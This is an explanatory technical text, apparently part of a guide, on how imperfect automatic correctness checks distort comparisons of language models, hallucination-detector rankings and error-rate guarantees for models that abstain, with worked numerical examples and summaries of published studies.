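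Two of the uncorrected differences, in law and in engineering, were almost exactly right. In each subject, the judge's estimates of the two models' accuracy were off by similar amounts, so the errors cancelled. An evaluator without the answer key could not have distinguished these two differences from the six inaccurate ones.

The mathematics results also show why testing for a difference in *J* is too weak a safeguard. With both judges, the interval for the difference in *J* between the models included zero, so the test gave no clear reason not to share error rates. Yet with each judge, the shared correction turned a near-tie into a lead for Qwen with an interval that excluded zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity clearly differed between the models, at 89% for Gemma 3 and 95% for Qwen.

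### Designing a fair comparison

To compare models, people should label a sample of each model's answers, preferably to the same questions. The evaluator can then apply PPI++ to each model separately. To get an interval for the difference, Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should keep both models' answers to a question together, so that a hard question affects both models.

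Detecting a small difference between two models takes many labels. For the terse and wordy models, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels each, the margin on the difference would be about ±6 points if the two estimates were independent, which is more than the true difference of four points. Using the same questions for both models usually reduces the margin, but 200 labels each may still be too few to tell which model is better.

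Making the answers more alike can take less work. If every model has to end its reply with a short answer, and the check is applied only to that answer, the check's sensitivity should differ less between terse and wordy models. The evaluator still has to confirm this on a labelled sample from each model.

Adding a model to the comparison means labelling some of its answers. Replacing the check does not require new labels, because the evaluator can calculate the new check's error rates on the answers that people have already labelled.

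## Testing hallucination detectors with imperfect labels

A hallucination detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong without seeing the reference answer, so it can run on questions that no dataset covers. Researchers test a detector on questions that have reference answers. A model answers the questions, the detector scores each answer, and the entailment check labels each answer correct or incorrect. False accepts and false rejects can cancel out in an accuracy figure, but they don't cancel out in this test because it depends on which answers the check mislabeled.

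The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. The measured AUROC rises to 1 if the check rejects the correct answer that scored 0.7, and falls to 0.5 if it rejects the one that scored 0.1.

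### Errors unrelated to the detector's scores

In the simplest case, the check's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, so the correct answers it rejects have the same distribution of scores as the correct answers it accepts, and the same holds for wrong answers. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that are correct, *b* the share of answers labelled correct that are wrong, and *A* the true AUROC. If we pick one answer from each labelled group, each may be correct or wrong, which gives four possible pairs.

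| Answer labelled wrong | Answer labelled correct | Probability of this pair | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Correct | Correct | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| Correct | Wrong | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *A* + (*a* + *b*)/2.

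In the running example of 1,000 answers, *a* is 0.32 and *b* is 0.04. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.64 × 0.90 + 0.18 = 0.756. Even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.82.

Unrelated errors pull every score towards 0.5 by the same factor. With enough data, they leave the order of the detectors unchanged as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves an equivalent formula for classifiers trained on mislabelled data. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for labels that flip at random with probability *p*. This version in effect sets both *a* and *b* to *p*, which is correct only if half the answers are wrong. If 20% of the answers are wrong and 10%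 of the labels flip, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.03, so a true score of 0.90 becomes 0.77 instead of the 0.82 that this version gives.

Because *a* and *b* depend on how often the model is right, the same detector can look worse on a more accurate model. The next table fixes the check's sensitivity at 90%, its specificity at 85% and the detector's true AUROC at 0.90.

| Model's true accuracy | *a* | *b* | Measured AUROC |
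|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.56 |

For the most accurate model, 98 of the 115 rejected answers are correct, so an excellent detector looks little better than guessing. A low AUROC on a strong model may therefore be due more to errors in the labels than to the detector.

### Answer length as a shared cause

The formula fails when some feature of an answer affects both the detector's score and the check's mistakes. Length is the best-documented example. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a ten-token answer and 0.015 for a forty-token one, so the longer answer looks far less certain. ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores. When ROUGE-L rejects a long correct answer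 that the detector has flagged, the flag is wrongly counted as a success.

In the running example, suppose half the correct answers and half the wrong ones are long. A detector that flags long answers is then useless, with a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose also that all 80 false rejects are long and all 30 false accepts are short.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled wrong | 180 | 70 |
| Labelled correct | 320 | 430 |

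Long answers make up 72% of the first group and 43% of the second, which gives the useless detector a measured AUROC of 0.65. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 whose scores are unrelated to the check's errors would measure 0.63 and rank below the useless one. The values of *a* and *b* are the same as before, so an audit that counts only false accepts and false rejects would not reveal the problem.

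Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested eight detectors with seven checks, on answers from four models to questions from four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with purpose-built detectors under checks based on word overlap or numerical representations of the text. It ranked last under AlignScore and a prompted language model, the checks that matched human judgments best.

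The check also changed the detectors' ranking. Three moved a lot: the product of token probabilities, perplexity (which averages over the tokens instead), and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations).

A factor that affects both the detector and the correctness check can also lower the detector's measured performance. A detector that gives long answers low hallucination scores would be penalised each time the check wrongly rejected one. Length is probably not the only such factor. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both make a model less certain of its answer and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

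### Semantic entropy and shared models

A detector and a check can make related mistakes because they use the same model. One detector where this could happen is semantic entropy, which itself relies on entailment. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
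2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
3. Compute −Σ *p* ln *p* over the groups, where *p* is a group's share of the probability. A simpler version uses its share of the answers.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model's answer is arbitrary. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats every time.

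Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while the three rival methods scored between 0.69 and 0.70. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment when grouping answers, and GPT-4 to label answers by comparing them with references. They validated the GPT-4 labels against human judgements.

One of their examples shows how the two steps could go wrong together. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high. The reference answer gives only the year. A check that requires entailment in both directions would reject the full date for the same reason, and the detector would appear to have correctly flagged an error.

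Using one entailment model for both steps makes such coincidences more likely. Farquhar and colleagues used two different models, but both came from OpenAI and may behave alike in some ways. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same problem when one language model serves as both detector and grader, though they expect the effect to be modest because good graders make few errors.

A detector trained on the check's labels can also learn the check's mistakes. The detector in *CHORD*, for example, is trained on some models' answers and tested on other models' answers, and the same rule labels both sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for semantic entropy, which needs no training labels. Some of that lead could come from predicting the labelling rule, and measuring how much would require human labels on the test answers.

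### From ROUGE labels to grader labels

*The Illusion of Progress* scored six detectors twice on the same answers, once against labels from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the three datasets. Length-normalised entropy measures the uncertainty of sampled answers without grouping them by meaning, and the last three detectors use the model's internal activations.

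| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, grader | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| LogDet | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset, 28 scored lower with the grader's labels than with ROUGE-L's, and 8 scored higher. Semantic entropy ranked first on both Llama and Mistral with the grader's labels, whereas eRank ranked first on Llama and EigenScore on Mistral with ROUGE-L's. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original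 score.

Labelling errors unrelated to the detectors' scores cannot explain these drops, because they would have lowered the results under ROUGE-L. If the grader's labels are true, about 37% of the Mistral answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong were correct. By the formula, unrelated errors on that scale would have lowered EigenScore's result from 0.66 under the grader's labels to about 0.60 under ROUGE-L's. Its result under ROUGE-L was 0.82, so ROUGE-L's errors must have been related to EigenScore's scores.

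Answer length probably accounts for much of the match. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers to make them longer without adding content. On Natural Questions, one repetition raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.94, and four raised it to 0.96.

But length does not explain every result. On Llama, perplexity correlated with length at 0.84, yet its average score barely changed between the two sets of labels. On Mistral the correlation was negative, which should have lowered perplexity's score under ROUGE-L, but that score was far too high.

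Length can also be a real sign of error. When the prompt included sample questions and answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral with the grader's labels. Only semantic entropy, at 0.73, did better. This seems to conflict with the study by Santilli and colleagues, where length ranked last, but their prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably left less variation in length to exploit.

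The grader's errors may also have made length look like a better detector than it is. In the study's human audit, people accepted as correct 26% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled wrong. The usual rate is probably lower, because the audit oversampled disputed answers. If the grader tended to reject correct answers because they were long, as Valjakka and colleagues found for graders told to penalise unsupported detail, the scores for length are still too high.

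### Noisy and clean labels for one dataset

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a dataset with several sets of labels. The dataset contains 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions with supplied passages. An answer counts as a hallucination if any sentence contradicts the passage or lacks support in it. The clean labels come from votes by up to six people per sentence. One noisy set comes from a language-model grader that agreed with the clean labels on 74.9% of answers. The researchers made another noisy set by flipping 15% of the clean labels at random.

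They report F1 instead of AUROC. The formula is the same as for token F1, but *p* is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations and *r* is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags.

| Detector | Clean labels | Grader's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (compares sampled answers) | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Grader without examples | 0.694 | – | 0.609 |
| Grader with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
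| Grader with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

With clean labels, the five detectors scored within about 0.03 of each other. With the grader's labels, two of them scored much higher, at 0.93 and 0.91, but both were variants of the grader that had apparently supplied those labels. The likely source is the version without examples, because it has no score against them and its accuracy on the clean labels was the same 74.9%. These two scores therefore mostly measure how little a grader's verdicts change when someone edits its prompt.

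The labels also raised the other two detectors' F1 scores but lowered their accuracy, from 75.7% to 74.7% for SelfCheckGPT and from 72.7% to 68.5% for the fine-tuned model. Randomly flipping labels lowered every F1 score, just as unrelated errors lower AUROC. It also moved the fine-tuned model from last place to first, but the F1 scores with flipped labels are too close for that ranking to mean much.

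The experiment is strong evidence that a grader's labels favour detectors built from the same grader. It is weaker evidence about language-model detectors in general, since none of those tested was built from an unrelated grader. The task also differs from comparing short answers with references, and a grader that made fewer errors could not distort the results as much.

### Picking the check that suits the detector

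A researcher can make almost any detector look good by trying several checks and publishing the most favourable one. To measure the size of this effect, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 detectors ranked in the top three on question-answering benchmarks, first using an average over several language-model judges and then using the check that most favoured that detector.

| Detector | In the top three, average over judges | In the top three, most favourable check |
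|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |

The choice of judge can affect the result even when no one is trying to manipulate it. A judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, and the answers it randomly misjudges in one run may happen to favor one detector. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

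They recommend computing the AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between judges, but not of mistakes the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer that is missing from an incomplete reference list. Tasks with exact tests, such as running generated code, avoid the labelling problem. But the best detectors differed from task to task, so a ranking on code is weak evidence of how detectors would rank on factual questions.

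### Tests to run before trusting a ranking

Researchers should fix the check, its threshold and its treatment of refusals before they see any detector's results. Refusals matter because *CHORD* counts them as truthful and *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, so a detector that gives "I don't know" a high score loses under the first rule and gains under the second. The following tests then need the automatic labels and an audit sample:

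1. Score the answers by length alone. If a detector barely beats length, recompute its AUROC using only pairs of similar length. In the invented example, the detector that flags long answers falls from 0.65 to 0.5.
2. Look for a link between the detector's scores and the check's mistakes. Among the answers that people labelled correct, compute the chance that one the check rejected has a higher detector score than one it accepted. A value near 0.5 suggests unrelated errors. In the length example it is 0.78. Repeat this for the wrong answers.
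3. Compute each detector's AUROC from the human labels alone. With 40 wrong and 160 correct answers, a score of 0.80 has a margin of about ±0.09, which is enough to expose a badly inflated score but not to separate close rivals.
4. Repeat the ranking with a grader from another model family, and never let a detector's own model supply the labels.

The second test needs enough mistakes by the check to compare. In the running example, a random audit of 200 answers contains about 16 false rejects and 6 false accepts, which could reveal only a strong link. Labelling extra rejected answers helps, and this test needs no weights because it compares accepted and rejected answers within one class. The third test needs weights if the sample is not random.

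If the second test finds no link, the researcher can reverse the formula to estimate the true AUROC:

*A* = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

This correction turns the measured 0.756 back into 0.90. The estimate is rough, because if *a* comes from 100 labelled rejections, the uncertainty in *a* alone allows any value from about 0.85 to 0.97. When the errors are related, the correction makes the estimate less accurate, and it would raise the useless length detector's score from 0.65 to 0.73.

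If two detectors swap ranks when the grader changes, and the human labels don't show which is better, the researcher should report a tie or label more answers.

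## Guaranteeing an error rate for a model that may decline to answer

A confidence score can also decide which answers a user gets to see. The model returns an answer if the score is high enough and otherwise replies "I don't know". This combination of a model and a rule for abstaining is a selective generator. For a question *x*, a generated answer *G*(*x*), a confidence score *f* and an abstention threshold *τ*, its output is

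*S*(*x*) = *G*(*x*) if *f* ≥ *τ*, and "I don't know" otherwise.

Minjae Lee and colleagues choose the threshold so that the error rate among the returned answers stays below a target with high probability. They call this rate FDR-E, the false discovery rate with respect to entailment:

FDR-E = P(*G*(*x*) does not entail the reference answer | *S*(*x*) ≠ "I don't know").

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Its FDR-E is 30/600, or 5%, and it has answered 60% of the questions. Both figures matter because a model could reach an FDR-E of zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

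Some guarantees instead limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, so "I don't know" counts as a success. The same model has an error rate of 3% by that measure. A model that answered only 100 of the 1,000 questions and got 50 of those answers wrong would have a rate of 5%. Readers therefore need to know which denominator a guarantee uses.

### The binomial bound

The evaluator can measure errors only on a labelled sample, the calibration set, and a low error count there may be luck. The binomial bound allows for this. If a sample of *n* answers contains *k* errors, the upper limit *U*(*k*; *n*, *δ*) is the lowest true error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is at most *δ*.

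Suppose people label 500 pairs of answers and find that the check falsely accepted 5, or 1%. If the true rate were 2.6%, we would expect 13 false accepts, and only about one sample in a hundred would contain 5 or fewer. The 99% confidence upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 2.6%. The limit gets closer to the observed rate as the sample grows.

| False accepts | Labelled pairs | Observed rate | Upper limit at 99% confidence |
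|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 500 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1% | 1.4% |

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, express the same limit as a quantile of the beta distribution, BetaInv(1 − *δ*; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*), which most statistics software can compute. For 5 false accepts in 500 pairs, the limit is BetaInv(0.99; 6, 495).

The simplest selective generator needs only human labels and this bound. The evaluator tries different abstention thresholds, counts the wrong answers the model would return at each, and keeps the lowest threshold whose upper limit on the error rate is below the target. COIN and the simpler of the two methods proposed by Minjae Lee and colleagues work this way.

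Each extra threshold tested raises the chance that one passes by luck, so Minjae Lee and colleagues divide *δ* among the tests. Their binary search needs about ten tests for 1,000 answers, so with a *δ* of 2%, each test gets 0.2%. If the target error rate is 25% and a threshold returns 400 answers, it passes with 70 wrong answers (an upper limit of about 24%) but fails with 80 (about 26%). Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure, so every test can use the full *δ*.

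### Adding answers that nobody has labelled

Human labels are expensive, so the second method of Minjae Lee and colleagues has an entailment classifier label more answers and allows for the classifier's mistakes. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of answers by whether each one entails its reference answer.
2. The program picks a candidate abstention threshold and sets aside every answer that the model would withhold.
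3. On the remaining human-labelled answers, it looks for the lowest entailment threshold that keeps the false entailment rate (false accepts as a share of the returned answers) below a chosen cap with high probability.
4. The estimated entailment set that results from this threshold labels the answers that people have not labelled.
5. The program bounds each term in the error decomposition (false accepts minus false rejects plus all rejections) and adds up the bounds.
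6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 with other abstention thresholds, looking for one that brings the total just under the target.

A higher entailment threshold in step 3 would also respect the cap, but at the cost of more false rejects.

Suppose 500 human-labelled and 5,000 unlabelled answers remain after step 2, and the cap on false accepts is 2.7%. A threshold that lets through 5 false accepts meets the cap, but one that lets through 6 fails because its upper limit is 2.9%. The table uses invented counts to show how the bounds combine, each at 99% confidence.

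| Term | Count | Observed rate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | At most 2.7% |
| False rejects | 40 of 500 | 8.0% | At least 5.5% |
| All rejections by the check | 1,100 of 5,000 | 22.0% | At most 23.4% |
| FDR-E | – | 15.0% | At most 20.6% |

The method subtracts false rejects, so it needs a lower bound on them. Each of the three bounds fails with probability at most 1%, so all three hold with probability at least 97%.

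The full method has three refinements. It tries five caps on false accepts and keeps the one with the lowest total. It averages this total with the limit from the human labels alone, weighting each by its share of the data. It also selects one or both of two confidence scores. The first is the probability the model gave to its answer. The second is self-consistency, which measures how well further answers sampled from the model entail the original answer.

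If no threshold meets the target, the program returns the lowest error rate limit it can guarantee. This can happen because a stricter abstention threshold does not always lower the error rate. Minjae Lee and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold never raises the rate if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated, but real scores rarely are. With a perfectly calibrated score, answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

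The longer method may not be worth using. In the example, the counts imply that about 75 of the 500 human-labelled answers are wrong. The human labels alone give an upper limit of 18.4% at the same 97% confidence, which is lower than the longer method's 20.6%. The longer method adds three worst cases, two of which depend on the 500 human labels. Machine-labelled answers can improve the limit only if the check makes very few mistakes.

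### Why false accepts need a cap

False accepts count wrong answers as correct, so the true error rate can exceed the measured one by as much as the false entailment rate. A low measured error rate therefore guarantees a low true rate only if the false entailment rate is capped. False rejects make the measured rate too high, so leaving them out of the calculation is safe. In the example, leaving them out would raise the limit on the true error rate from 20.6% to 26.1%. That limit is still valid but exceeds the 25% target, so the model would have to decline more questions.

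Exact match takes this to an extreme, since it makes almost no false accepts but a great many false rejects. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of questions that a model must decline. Let *μ* be its error rate when it answers everything and *α* the target. If it answers a share *p* of the questions, its wrong answers make up at most *αp* + (1 − *p*) of the total, even if everything it withheld was wrong. Since this must be at least *μ*, the model has to decline a share of at least

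(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT had an error rate (*μ*) of 28.6% by human judgement and 87.4% by exact match. To meet a target of 25%, it would have to decline at least 5% of the questions by human judgement, but at least 83% by exact match. Similarly, five models in Kotte's own Natural Questions results had an average error rate of 80.4% by exact match, so a target of 10% would require them to decline 78% of the questions.

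These are minimums, which a model can reach only if its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

### The experiment on Natural Questions

Minjae Lee and colleagues tested their methods on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, two models that are long out of date. They had 4,595 labelled answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, and used four fifths for calibration and the rest for testing. The longer method used only three quarters of the calibration labels, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers for each model. They aimed for an FDR-E of 25%, with a *δ* of 2%.

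| Method | GPT-3.5: FDR-E | GPT-3.5: questions answered | Alpaca: FDR-E | Alpaca: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine labels, automatic choice of score | 15.9% | 73% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Human labels only, self-consistency score | 22.1% | 86% | 9.8% | 41% |
| Exact match, answer-probability score | 13.4% | 55% | 3.6% | 16% |

The longer method met the target for both models. The simpler one answered more questions when it used self-consistency, and its error rate was still below 25%. But it had a third more human labels, and when it used answer probability instead, it answered far fewer questions, about 65% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for Alpaca. So the main advantage of the longer method here was that it chose a good score automatically. An evaluator with a few thousand labels could start with the simpler method and compare scores on a separate part of the labelled data.

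Exact match could not certify the target in any of 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5 data, while the simpler method with entailment labels did so in all 100. Judged by the human labels, the answers returned under exact match were well within the target, but the exact-match labels could not establish this. The exact-match procedure also withheld Alpaca's correct answer that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, which the longer method returned.

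All the error rates in the table are below the target, some far below it, so the models declined questions they could have answered. Minjae Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, especially for Alpaca. They also tested GPT-3.5 on SQuAD questions whose reference answers people had rewritten as full statements. With a target of 15%, the longer method had an FDR-E of 9.2% and answered 85% of the questions.

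### A version for program code

People can usually tell whether one sentence entails another, but they can't easily tell by reading whether two programs do the same thing. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) therefore replaces the entailment judgement with unit tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give.

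The researchers generate the tests by fuzzing, a technique that security researchers use to find bugs. A fuzzing tool runs the reference program on random inputs and keeps changing them to reach different parts of the code. Each input and its output become a test. They collected at least 600 tests for each problem.

A generated program counts as correct if it would pass at least a fraction 1 − *α* of such tests. In most of the experiments *α* was 0.35, so a program could fail up to 35% of the tests and still count as correct. This is much more lenient than the usual standard in programming, where one failed test makes a solution wrong.

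The check accepts a program once a lower binomial bound on its pass rate reaches 1 − *α*. If the required rate is 65%, seven passes out of seven are enough at 95% confidence, because a program just below that rate would pass all seven only about 5% of the time. A program with a less clear record needs more tests, up to a maximum of 150. Once the number of tests is fixed, the final verdict should come from fresh tests, because checking after every test and stopping at the first favourable result would give a wrong program many chances to be accepted.

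Because the chance of a false accept is at most *ε* (0.05 in the experiments), the true error rate is at most *ε* plus the measured rate. This bound leaves out false rejects, which is safe but makes the model decline some questions it could have answered. It requires no human labels.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o on four sets of programming problems.

| Dataset | Target | Error rate without abstention | Error rate with abstention | Problems answered |
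|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 34% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

Only APPS was a real test of the method, since GPT-4o already met the targets on the other three datasets without declining anything. On HumanEval the method still withheld most answers, probably because the dataset has only 164 problems and the binomial bound is wide for small samples. Exact match allowed answers to less than 1% of the problems in every dataset, because a generated program is almost never identical to the reference program.

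Generating extra tests did not increase the number of APPS problems the method answered. The method also answered 34% of the problems with just 21 of the tests that come with each problem, at almost the same error rate.

Fuzzing needs a reference program, so it works for calibration but not for a new problem that nobody has solved. This limits one of the confidence scores that Jeong and colleagues tested, which includes the share of fuzzing tests that the new program passes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* that tests written by a language model are not a reliable substitute, since the model may also misread the problem when it writes the tests.

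One study measures confidence by whether programs from several models behave alike, though without a guaranteed error rate. A single model often repeats the same mistake. The study sampled six programs for each problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. When all six came from one model, five or more shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When each model supplied three, the figure was 6%. A confidence score that exposes such mistakes would let a selective generator answer more questions at the same target error rate.

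### When the calibration labels are wrong

The guarantee covers errors as the calibration labels define them. If the labellers accept "2008" as entailing "December 25, 2008", the selective generator can return such answers without their counting toward its error limit. If 3% of the returned answers are wrong but would be labelled correct, the true FDR-E can exceed the guaranteed limit by three points. Wrong reference answers cause the same problem, because an answer that repeats the reference's mistake counts as correct.

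Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous. Suppose a model returns 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a random 10% of the labels are flipped. About 95 correct answers count as wrong and 5 wrong ones count as correct, so the measured error rate rises from 5% to 14%. The method then withholds more answers.

Two experiments confirm this effect, and the guarantee held in both. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters claims that a model makes about images. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels raised the share of claims it withheld from 25% to 77%, while the true error rate fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the labels made the system almost useless by reducing the share of questions it answered from 85% to 8.5%, although the error rate never exceeded its limit.

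Real checks make systematic mistakes. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries. The usual check runs the generated query and the reference query on one database and compares the results. It can falsely accept a query with a different meaning that happens to return the same result. They used this check to calibrate two models to give wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions, without counting abstentions as wrong. When two experts judged the answers, the models' error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%.

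A stricter check, which compares the queries on several databases, did not solve the problem. The experts judged 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers it accepted to be wrong. They judged only about 37% and 36% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, so most of its rejections were false rejects. Defective references were one cause, and Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions had a defective reference. An evaluator therefore needs to audit the labels and references before calibration, because neither a stricter check nor a larger sample would correct errors in them.

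Another approach lets the check abstain as well. *SCOPE* (2026) has a language model judge which of two replies is better and limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the model gives with enough confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same idea to factual answers and lets the judge look up evidence. The evaluator could then pass the undecided cases to people. These methods also need correct labels to calibrate the judge.

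*Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a test of whether a model that always answers has a true failure rate below a chosen limit. The test uses a large set of answers labelled by a judge, and estimates the judge's error rates from a small set labelled by humans.

### False details

A guarantee on FDR-E does not rule out false details that pass the forward test, such as the wrong opening month for the Barcelona Games, no matter how strict the target is.

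Conformal factuality, a method that Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, is better suited to this problem because it removes doubtful claims instead of whole answers. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score.
2. Find the claims that the reference answer does not entail, and record the highest score among them.
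3. Sort these recorded scores and set the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration answers. With 99 answers and an *α* of 10%, this is the 90th-lowest score.
4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its highest-scoring unsupported claim will fall at or below the threshold with at least 90% probability. When it does, the reference supports every claim that remains.

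This is the reverse test applied to each claim, so true details that the reference omits also count as unsupported. The method therefore needs references much more complete than a short answer. Wang and colleagues object that it can remove many accurate claims and leave a vague answer. Some versions, including the one in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), can use an entailment model to judge whether the reference supports a claim. The entailment model's false accepts then weaken the guarantee, as they do for whole answers.

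### Questions from another source

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. It also assumes that the human-labelled answers are a random sample, so an evaluator cannot simply reuse an audit that oversampled rejected answers.

Even when these assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average. If 900 returned answers concern history and 20% of them are wrong, and 100 concern medicine and 70% of them are wrong, the overall FDR-E is 25%. A user who asks only medical questions would then face a 70% error rate, even though the model meets a limit of 25%.

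Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another to test what happens when the questions change. In all 16 cases, the model's error rate without abstention was above the target. The fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them.

Thresholds that adjusted after each answer also missed it in 14. But the published rule lowers the threshold when errors are too frequent, which makes the model answer more questions. This result is therefore weak evidence against adjustable thresholds in general. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops another way to learn from feedback during use when to abstain.

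Adjusting a threshold requires checking whether the returned answers were right. With that feedback, Kotte's monitoring procedure can at least detect that a guarantee no longer applies. The procedure certified none of the 16 cases. Without such feedback, the evaluator should label a new random sample and recalibrate whenever the model or its questions change.
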